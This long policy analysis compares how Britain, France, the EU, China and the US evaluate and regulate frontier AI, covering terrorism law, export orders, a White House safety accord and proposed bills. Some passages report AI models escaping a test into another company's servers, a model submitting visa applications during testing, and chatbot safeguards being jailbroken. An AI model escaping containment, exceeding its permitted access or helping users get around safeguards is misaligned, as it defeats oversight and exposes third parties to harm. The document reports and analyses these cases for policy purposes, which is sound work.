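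Hall thought that existing British law covered the use of chatbots for attacks. Anyone who uses a chatbot to prepare an attack commits the offence of preparing terrorism. Keeping a chatbot's advice on how to drive a vehicle into a crowd on a bridge, for example, can be an offence even if the user never meant to act on it. Someone in Britain who saved a plan like those GAO obtained would need a reasonable excuse for having it.

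Hall thought that radicalisation by chatbot was the hardest problem. He described a "closed loop" in which one person talks to a chatbot and nobody else sees the conversation. The user can urge the chatbot to commit murder for a banned organisation without breaking terrorism law, because a chatbot isn't a person and the user has published nothing. If the chatbot urges the user to do the same, it commits no offence either. Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who confided in a virtual-girlfriend chatbot before entering the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen.

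Chatbot makers are rarely liable. A developer who builds a model to help terrorists commits several offences, but one who builds an ordinary model with poor safeguards commits none. Hall compared such developers to knife manufacturers, whose products also have good and bad uses. The law on assisting crime fills some of the gap. A person who supplies a bot designed to write bomb manuals can be liable for merely believing that somebody will use it. But if the bot is designed to write material encouraging terrorism, prosecutors generally have to prove that the supplier intended it to help someone commit the offence.

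One solution is to treat terrorist chatbots like hacking tools, which are already illegal in Britain to make or supply for criminal use. Prosecutors wouldn't then have to connect the maker to a particular user. Hall found such an offence surprisingly difficult to word. An offence of making AI intended to produce terrorist statements could catch a satirist. It could also catch the developer of a popular general-purpose model. The developer knows that someone among millions of users will ask for such statements, and English courts can treat virtual certainty as intention.

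Limiting the offence to programs "specifically designed" for terrorist content would protect ordinary developers, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a program was designed for that purpose, because terrorist content has a narrow legal meaning. Hall therefore preferred an offence covering programs designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling every offender a terrorist.

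The proposal is well made, but it doesn't fit the case that prompted much of the concern. Chail's chatbot was designed to be a girlfriend, not to stir up hatred, so the new offence would not have covered its makers. Nor would it cover a bot that encouraged attacks on the government or on phone masts. Hall found little evidence of an existing problem that required new laws. His better argument for acting early was that Parliament had taken many years to respond to terrorists' use of the internet.

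Some of Hall's assumptions are already out of date. In 2025 he expected safeguards to be slow to get around, and fear of surveillance to put terrorists off using online models until good offline ones were available. But GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in less than 12 hours each, and open-weight models, which people can run offline if they have the equipment, are now only months behind on hacking. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, again found the problems that had worried him: online inspiration, plots by people acting alone, and children and young people drawn into terrorism.

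In December 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, accepted that terrorism law is hard to apply to developers. Her *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) agreed to consider Hall's recommendation as part of the government's wider plans for AI legislation, but did not promise a particular offence or a date. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded Hall in November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). The government has also commissioned a review of the offence of encouraging terrorism, and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website* invites evidence for it. If Parliament widens or narrows that offence, it will also change which chatbot output counts as terrorist content.

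The United States could use a similar reviewer for its secret AI tests. Jones can't review the tests of Britain's institute, however, because his job is to review terrorism and state threats legislation. Parliament would have to extend his powers or create a second post.

### France's network of testers

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French initials) on January 31, 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers the institute with the economy ministry's enterprise department.

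INESIA has no separate legal existence. It brings together four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which the SGDSN oversees
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms

Their joint programme covers national security risks, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models. The American equivalent would be a committee of the defensive part of the NSA, a university laboratory and NIST, with the White House and the Commerce Department as joint chairs. Including different kinds of bodies makes it harder for one agency's interests to dominate, but a committee of four bodies with other duties may work slowly.

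ANSSI defends computers but, unlike the NSA, doesn't spy, which in France is the job of separate intelligence services. It therefore has no use for a new model as a weapon, and no reason to declare a model dangerous in order to get early access. But its staff may know less about attacking networks than people who do it every day.

INESIA has done most of its public testing with other countries. In 2025 France joined their AI institutes in testing how well safeguards worked in different languages and whether AI agents leaked data or helped with fraud and hacking. The participants published their methods and results. The French Sénat put the SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, up €23 million, but this also pays for cybersecurity and other work, so it doesn't show how much France spends on evaluating AI.

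### The European Union's civilian regulator

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

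The Commission couldn't investigate or punish developers for neglecting their duties until August, a year after those duties began (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while other authorities share enforcement of other parts of the law (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

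The office, a civilian regulator, supervises models without a police or intelligence agency. National security remains the responsibility of member states, but the office's work still covers the main security risks. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, which are also the NSA's subject; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

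Staffing is a weakness of the EU's AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it still needs staff who can judge their work. It also lacks the intelligence on foreign hackers that GCHQ and the NSA collect.

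It is too early to judge how open the EU will be, because the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months. European law also requires the office to protect companies' trade secrets, so this civilian regulator may publish less about the models it examines than the British institute does, even though the office can force companies to hand over their models and the institute has to ask.

### China's internet regulator and police

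China regulates chatbots mainly as sources of information that might influence the public. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model for internal use without following them.

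A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it opens. Under older rules for such internet services, companies submit their assessments to both the local internet regulator and the local police. Officials can also inspect a service and require its provider to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithms work.

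A technical standard of February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, shows what such an assessment involves. The company, or an assessor it hires, prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

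The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, because without it a chatbot that refused everything would pass. But a service can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still meet the 90 per cent requirement. GAO's test showed that a good average score means little when a user keeps trying.

The 31 risks begin with threats to state power and the socialist system, and also include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. China combines police involvement with a long list of risks, several of which Britain's institute dropped when it changed its name. The list is long partly because the government wants to control what people read, so its length does not show how well the rules protect the public.

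The regulator publishes the names of registered services, 346 of them by the end of March 2025, but not their test results. A customer can therefore check that a chatbot has permission to operate but can't see by what margin it passed.

### Secrecy, risks and the number of cases

Britain's institute gained a Home Office team and closer links with intelligence agencies in February 2025. It has since published on hacking, persuasion and its own mistakes, which is much more than would be expected if the involvement of security agencies caused secrecy. The White House reportedly ordered the American pause in the same month that the NSA took on its new role, but nobody has shown that the NSA asked for the pause.

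Who decides what to publish seems to matter more than which agencies help with the tests. Britain's institute has so far released results as a research body would, but it is part of a government department and no law guarantees its independence. A future prime minister could order the same kind of pause as the White House did.

The evidence that a security focus narrows the list of risks is slightly better. When the British government renamed the institute, it dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and the American centre's instructions of June 2025 emphasised hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. But both changes followed elections that brought in new governments with their own views on AI, so the security agencies may have had little to do with them. Britain also still studies persuasion and loss of control, and China lists more risks than any other country.

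Five governments are too few to settle either question. Suppose the two that put security agencies in charge were also the only two secretive ones. Even that perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two governments out of five. The actual match is far from perfect. The five governments also influence one another. For example, France has to apply EU law, and the United States renamed its institute less than four months after the United Kingdom did.

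## What the agencies can require of developers

American security agencies cannot fine a developer that refuses to let them examine a model, as the European Union's AI Office can. The NSA reviews the unreleased models that companies choose to show it, CISA can give orders only to other government agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs a task force that relies on promises. The Commerce Department, acting under export laws, issued the order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

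| Power | Who uses it | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directives | CISA | A 2014 law on federal computer security | Civilian federal agencies | No fine, but trouble with the White House and Congress |
| Review before release | NSA and other agencies | Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None in the order |
| Prosecution for hacking and fraud | Justice Department | Criminal law | Anyone who commits the crime | Prison or a fine |
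| Government contracts | Mainly the defence department | Purchasing law and the contracts themselves | Companies that want the business | Lost sales |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who exports controlled products or technology | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| The accord of September 29 | White House task force | None | Six companies, by their own promise | None in the accord |

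### CISA's directives

A binding operational directive is an order to civilian federal agencies to protect their computers in a particular way. In 2014, Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue these directives, and CISA exercises it. The directives don't cover the computers of the military or the intelligence agencies.

In section 2 of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian government systems and expand the use of AI-based defensive tools. CISA could, for example, tell the Agriculture Department to fix a flaw within three days, but it couldn't tell Northgate, the fictional developer, to change its model Kestrel. Even an agency that ignores a directive doesn't pay a fine, though it may have to explain itself to the White House budget office and Congress.

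A directive can still hurt a company by taking away customers. In September 2017 DHS used one to make civilian agencies remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared the Russian government could exploit them. Kaspersky sued and lost. CISA could probably make agencies remove an AI model with a serious security flaw in the same way. The developer would lose its civilian government customers but could keep selling the model to everybody else.

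### A voluntary review and a criminal law

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the classified test and the review before release, doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Northgate could therefore refuse to show Kestrel to the NSA and put it on sale the next day without breaking the law. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless calls the scheme voluntary "in form" and expects it to have mandatory implications. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump in September to publish the terms. Until he does, outsiders can't check whether the terms put developers who refuse at a disadvantage.

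The disclaimer about licensing in Trump's order applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore did not create a licensing system, but the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law, and it did so ten days later.

In Section 4 of the order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. The Federal Register text cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Trump created no new offence, which would have required Congress. Commentary on the order tends to overlook DHS's role in enforcement. The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, has legal authority to investigate computer crime.

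These laws suit misuse much better than loss of control. The main computer intrusion offences require intent, which is clear when a gang tells a model to break into a hospital's computers. But when OpenAI's models escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's servers, nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. A developer also doesn't usually commit a crime when a customer misuses its product, so prosecution may deter hackers but gives Northgate little reason to test Kestrel more carefully.

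### Contracts and early access

The government can also reward cooperation. In May 2026 the defence department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The NSA is part of that department, so a company that refuses the NSA's request for early access may worry about its next contract, although Executive Order 14409 does not link early access to contracts.

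A customer that badly wants a capable model may use a contract to push the developer to loosen its restrictions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was over limits on use that the company refused to remove.

Early access mostly benefits the trusted partners, who get time to repair their systems. The developer gains less, though it may learn about a weakness before its customers do, and it can tell critics that the government has looked at the model. That may be reason enough to take part if the review is almost no burden. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". A small company would have less reason to take part if it had to assign five of its twenty engineers to the review for a month.

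### The export order of June 12

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026. Three days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both models and to prevent foreign nationals living abroad or in the United States from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters.

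The administration said it feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia might get the models, and that people might use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic said officials believed they knew of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for attackers.

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, which it said was the only way to comply. A company can block most visitors from Moscow by their internet addresses, but it can't tell whether a subscriber in Denver is an American or a visiting Canadian. As a result, American customers also lost access under an order about foreigners, three days after they had started using the models.

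The company disputed the reason too. It said that the jailbreak it had seen uncovered only "minor" flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. This is an argument about uplift, since blocking Fable achieves very little if a spy can get the same help from a competitor's chatbot. It is a good argument about the flaws in the demonstration, but a method that gets past a safeguard for minor flaws might also work for serious ones, so officials had some reason to worry about what the next user of the jailbreak would find. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguard, so it doesn't by itself explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5.

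Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which explains how an order about exports could reach users in Denver. It also suited an administration that wanted to act quickly, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual requirements for public consultation and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A company that receives such a letter has to comply before disputing it.

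The shutdown lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic's staff were negotiating with the administration by June 16, and on July 23 Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the controls had "temporarily blocked" access. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to change the models to get them back on sale.

Export law is a poor tool for controlling misuse because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify every customer's nationality, a criminal gang in Florida could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Toronto lost access. The law was written to keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands, and it does this better for physical goods such as chips than for an online service with millions of users.

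Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It warned that orders like this one, if applied broadly, could "essentially halt" the release of advanced models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in giving that warning, but it had also asked for the government to have a legal power to stop releases, which goes further than Executive Order 14409.

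The episode probably made voluntary requests harder to refuse. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the White House had asked for. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, but its executives had just watched a rival lose two products. On August 4 five Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the administration's "unpredictable oversight", according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Unpredictability may make companies more obedient in the short run, but it also gives them a reason to hide problems, since they can't know what an honest report will lead to.

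### The accord of September 29

Trump's next step was an agreement. On September 29 he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
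- A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent board members that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The design resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, perhaps because Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions that the measures could later be turned into law.

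Participants disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit the accord, which sets out a sensible structure and leaves the companies to enforce it.

Trump then gave the work to the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Clayton chairs. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as hacking and the protection of infrastructure, biological risks and other dual-use technology, and control over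 models and responsibility for them. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they did not attach a penalty to the warning. Stan reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, would build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

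On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
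| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The dates are an improvement on the September text, which had none. But the companies have not agreed when auditors must finish, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the audit took two years. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor reports to that committee, so an unfavourable finding does not have to reach the government unless it falls under Michael's reporting system.

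A company that misses a deadline pays nothing under the accord, but it might face action from the Federal Trade Commission if it deceives consumers. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, heads the commission. If Northgate had signed the accord and then advertised an outside audit that never took place, the commission could investigate the advertisement. The commission would find it much harder to make a case against a company that openly admitted it was late.

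DHS has no visible role in any of this. The officials Stan names as attending the December meeting are Clayton, Michael, Ferguson, the personnel chief Scott Kupor and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run the working group on the accord. The Associated Press reported that when Trump created the task force, he said it would consult operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators are CISA's usual partners, so CISA staff may well help behind the scenes, but nobody from DHS leads the task force.

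### What Congress might require

Several proposals in Congress would replace promises with legal duties. Their sponsors disagree about which agency should be in charge.

| Proposal | Agency in charge | What it would require | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA for access and testing, with a risk board based at NIST | Register models and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |
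| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Submit the most advanced systems to a federal testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Commerce Department's testing centre | Publish safety reports, report incidents and accept audits by licensed firms | $1 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Shut down or limit a model when ordered to in an emergency | A charge for failing to comply |

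Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the first of these bills in July 2026. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), it would combine a mandatory testing environment for the most advanced models with a voluntary system for reporting incidents. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, reports in *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* that companies would also have to give the NSA a model's weights. That is a bigger demand than letting officials use the model, because anyone who stole the government's copy would have the whole product.

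But the NSA couldn't stop a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, notes that a developer wouldn't need approval or have to fix what the testers found. If the NSA discovered on day 20 that Kestrel could break into power stations, Northgate could still release it on day 22. The advance notice would still be useful, because the government could warn the power companies. Anthropic said it would accept a stronger power that let the government block unsafe releases.

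The minimum fine is also small for a large company. A developer with sales of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so $100,000 is less than 0.4 per cent of its daily sales. At $100,000 a day, its fines would take more than eight years to reach the European Union's maximum of 3 per cent of one year's turnover. A court could impose more than the minimum, but a percentage of sales would be a better basis for the fine.

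A September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the Energy Department responsible for evaluating AI risk. FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's retreat from safety rules. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the department would have 90 days to set up its programme. It lists no progress since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The department's laboratories have the computers and the weapons experts but less experience with ordinary commercial software, and 90 days is very little time to hire people who have that experience.

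The draft Great American AI Act would instead write the Commerce Department's centre into law. The centre would license private organisations to audit developers, who would have to report the hazards the auditors found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics called the auditing regime "aggressive". A small office could license auditors more easily than it could test every model itself, but even licensing may be too much for a centre with $10 million a year. CISA would have a supporting role. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would give grants to developers of important open-source software to fix flaws in this freely shared code, on which many commercial products depend.

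A fifth proposal, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, places more duties on larger companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The act would also give the government an emergency power. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge.

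Only the AI Kill Switch Act would put DHS in charge. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, describes a power to order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and Roll Call reports that the emergencies include loss of control. The terrorism assessment bill would also give DHS work but would put no duties on developers.

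Congress could combine some of these proposals by having the Commerce centre oversee audits, using the NSA and the Energy laboratories as specialist testers, and leaving emergency orders to DHS. Each job would then go to an agency with some relevant experience. Congress has little time, because any bill it hasn't passed by January 2027 will lapse.

### Whether DHS could do the job

Lieu and Moran's choice of DHS makes some sense. The department already runs the federal response to hurricanes and large cyberattacks, and CISA knows which hospitals and power companies depend on which software. Switching off a widely used model could itself cause an emergency, for example if ambulance services used it to direct their crews. DHS is better placed than the NSA to find out whether a shutdown would have such effects.

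DHS is much less able to tell whether a model is out of control. Suppose that late on a Friday night, Northgate reports that a copy of its model Kestrel has been opening accounts on other companies' servers. DHS would have to read the logs, judge whether Northgate's engineers can contain the model, and decide whether to shut down every copy or just one. The department has no established team of model testers, so it would have to call staff at the Commerce centre or trust Northgate. Congress could make the decision easier by listing in advance the facts that justify an order, such as evidence that a model has entered an outside system and that its developer can't stop it.

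CISA is the obvious place to build such a team, but it had no Senate-confirmed director in May 2026 and, after a year of cuts, was still reviewing its services in October. An acting director can sign directives but is in a weak position to overrule an AI company's chief executive who can call the president directly.

In a letter of May 7, Senator Schumer described the funding DHS had suspended for cyberattack warnings to states and localities as "congressionally-mandated". The department said it was moving to a new model of support. Schumer asked how it would assess the risks to local infrastructure before powerful AI models became widely available, and how it would help local governments find people with AI skills. A department that has trouble maintaining its existing warnings would need more money and staff before it could also supervise developers.

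DHS has had trouble keeping track of its own AI. In February 2024, GAO examined the department's public AI inventory, which listed two cybersecurity uses, and officials admitted that one wasn't AI. DHS reviewed entries before publishing them but didn't check whether they belonged on the list. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake was awkward for a department that was about to advise the president on AI and weapons.

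The other tool looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats so that CISA doesn't share it unnecessarily. GAO checked the tool against 11 recommended practices and found that DHS had fully followed four and partly followed five. DHS had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or checked that the data were reliable. By January 2025 it had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations, so the audit is now better evidence that DHS responds to outside scrutiny than that it can't manage AI.

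In a newer and less encouraging assessment, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its agency that arrests and deports people, have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set for government use of AI. A secretive agency may still understand its systems very well. But a regulator would be in a stronger position to ask Northgate for complete and timely reports if it supplied such reports itself.

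### A user of AI as its judge

DHS also uses AI for enforcement, which gives it a stake in the products it would judge. Suppose ICE buys a service built on Kestrel that searches case files and suggests whom to investigate. CISA then learns that a simple trick makes Kestrel reveal any document it has read. A public warning would help every hospital that uses the model, but it would also embarrass ICE and might interrupt its operations. Both agencies answer to the same Secretary, who would have a reason to delay the warning even if everyone acted in good faith.

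Harm from the government's own use of AI might also go unexamined. The FRONTIER Act's definition of the risks it covers expressly excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If an AI service pointed ICE to the wrong man because he shared a name with a suspect, the harm would involve neither misuse by a terrorist nor a model escaping control. Other laws may protect the man, but an agency that assessed AI under this definition would not have to count the harm to him.

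People who run AI systems can learn things that outside evaluators miss. After GAO's audit, CISA set up a monthly display for its tool that detects personal information, showing how many items the tool detects and how often it is wrong. Staff who watch those figures for a year learn how the tool handles misspelt names and unfamiliar formats, which a test on tidy data might not reveal. Border officers and investigators presumably learn similar things from the tools they use.

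That experience is most relevant to tools of the same kind. Knowing how often software misses a telephone number does little to help evaluators decide whether Kestrel could take over a power station. DHS can share what it learns without having the final say. ICE and CISA could send records of failures to the Commerce centre, as airlines send fault reports to aircraft makers, and let evaluators who don't use the product for enforcement judge what the failures mean.

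If Congress gives DHS power over developers, it could also separate the officials who issue warnings from those who buy AI, and require CISA to tell the public about serious flaws by a fixed deadline, whoever the customer is. The department's inspector general could check compliance. That office ran the covert tests at airport checkpoints, so it has some experience reporting failures to the Secretary.

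## Which AI risks gain and lose attention

Governments employ security agencies to look for enemies, so when these agencies lead a government's work on AI, officials might focus more on hostile actors, cyberattacks and weapons, and less on loss of control, discrimination, harm to ordinary users and economic disruption. In the United States and Britain, hacking has clearly gained attention and discrimination has lost it. Loss of control doesn't fit the pattern. It disappeared from official lists of AI risks in 2025, but Britain's testers kept working on it, and by autumn 2026 both governments were discussing it again.

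### Securitisation theory

In *Security* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a problem becomes a security matter when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that description. The speaker can then justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency orders, that the audience would otherwise reject. Buzan and colleagues called this process securitisation.

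If a chatbot gives hackers useful advice, officials who see it as a faulty product would probably hold a hearing, draft a rule and give companies months to comment. If they see it as a threat to the nation, they may restrict it by letter the same week and keep their reasons secret.

Critics have found several problems with the theory. Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, argued that security professionals create threats mostly through routine work, such as building databases and watch lists, not dramatic speeches. Lene Hansen pointed out that some people can't speak up about the dangers they face, so a theory built on speeches overlooks them. Hansen wrote about violence against women, but the point also applies to a job applicant who never learns that software rejected them.

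The theory also gives no way to tell a real threat from an exaggerated one. Officials who warn of an invasion are securitising it whether or not one is coming, so showing that a government has securitised AI doesn't show that the government was wrong. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, think the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what different governments then do about it.

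American policy in June 2026 only partly fits the theory. In the opening section of the order he signed on June 2, printed in the Federal Register, Trump promised to harden computer systems against "external threats" but refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The early review he set up was voluntary. Lutnick's export order ten days later, which took two models off the market without public consultation, is a much better example of an exceptional measure. Calling AI a security matter probably made that step easier to justify, but officials didn't use emergency powers every time they described AI that way.

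### The words officials put near "safety"

Guo and Zhang applied the theory to official European Union, United States and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms appeared in the same 15-word span, linked pairs that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and looked for the terms with the most links.

In the American texts, "risk" had links to about 39 per cent of the other terms, followed by "AI" and "right" (37 per cent each) and "privacy" (35 per cent). On a second measure, which gave extra weight to links with other well-connected terms, the leading terms were education, employment, finance, justice and health. Neither list contains a word for an enemy, and American officials in those years wrote about AI largely as something that affects people at school, at work and in court.

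The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can't by itself express the move from one to the other that a British minister announced in 2025.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for fundamentally different things. Word counts are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Some of the difference may come from the type of text, since a statute like the EU's AI Act is bound to mention certificates and documentation far more than an executive order does. The American texts also predate the NSA's new role. Repeating the count on texts from 2026 would test whether "adversary" and "cyber" have replaced "employment" and "privacy".

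### Seven official lists of risks

Until somebody does that, the table offers a simpler comparison of which risks appear in seven official documents. "General terms" means a broad phrase covers the subject. For instance, the American institute's founding mission referred to national security, public safety and individual rights. The last row is based on Mascellino's account of the accord.

| Document | Hacking | Weapons | Loss of control | Discrimination | Harm to users | Jobs |
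|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British institute's founding aims, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| American institute's founding mission, 2024 | General terms | General terms | General terms | General terms | General terms | No |
| British institute's remit on its renaming, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Ruled out | Only crimes such as fraud | No |
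| American centre's mission since June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The lists of risks got shorter in 2025, at least a year before Trump gave the NSA's director the decision on covered models. Britain's Technology Secretary and America's Commerce Secretary, neither of whom runs a security agency, announced the changes. Politicians in both countries adopted a security framing without first handing the work to intelligence agencies.

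Trump's Executive Order 14409 has the narrowest list of risks and is the only one of the seven documents that puts an intelligence agency in charge of a decision. This supports the claim less strongly than it seems to, because the comparison with Biden's order is unfair. Biden's order tried to cover all of AI policy in one document, including workers, civil rights and consumers, while Trump's is mainly about protecting computers and so concentrates on attacks on them. A fairer comparison would set Biden's order against everything the Trump administration has signed on AI.

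Loss of control regained attention in the September accord, in which companies promised controls to keep their models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face's servers by then, and that incident may have done more to revive interest in the risk than any argument about framing. Discrimination and effects on jobs have not regained attention.

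### From wording to work

A mission statement is easy to change, and staff may carry on with the same work afterward. The posts that AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists on its website help to check whether its work changed. On March 11, 2025, less than four weeks after its renaming, AISI set out an approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. All four posts it files under "Control", a field of research on keeping untrustworthy models in check, date from after the renaming.

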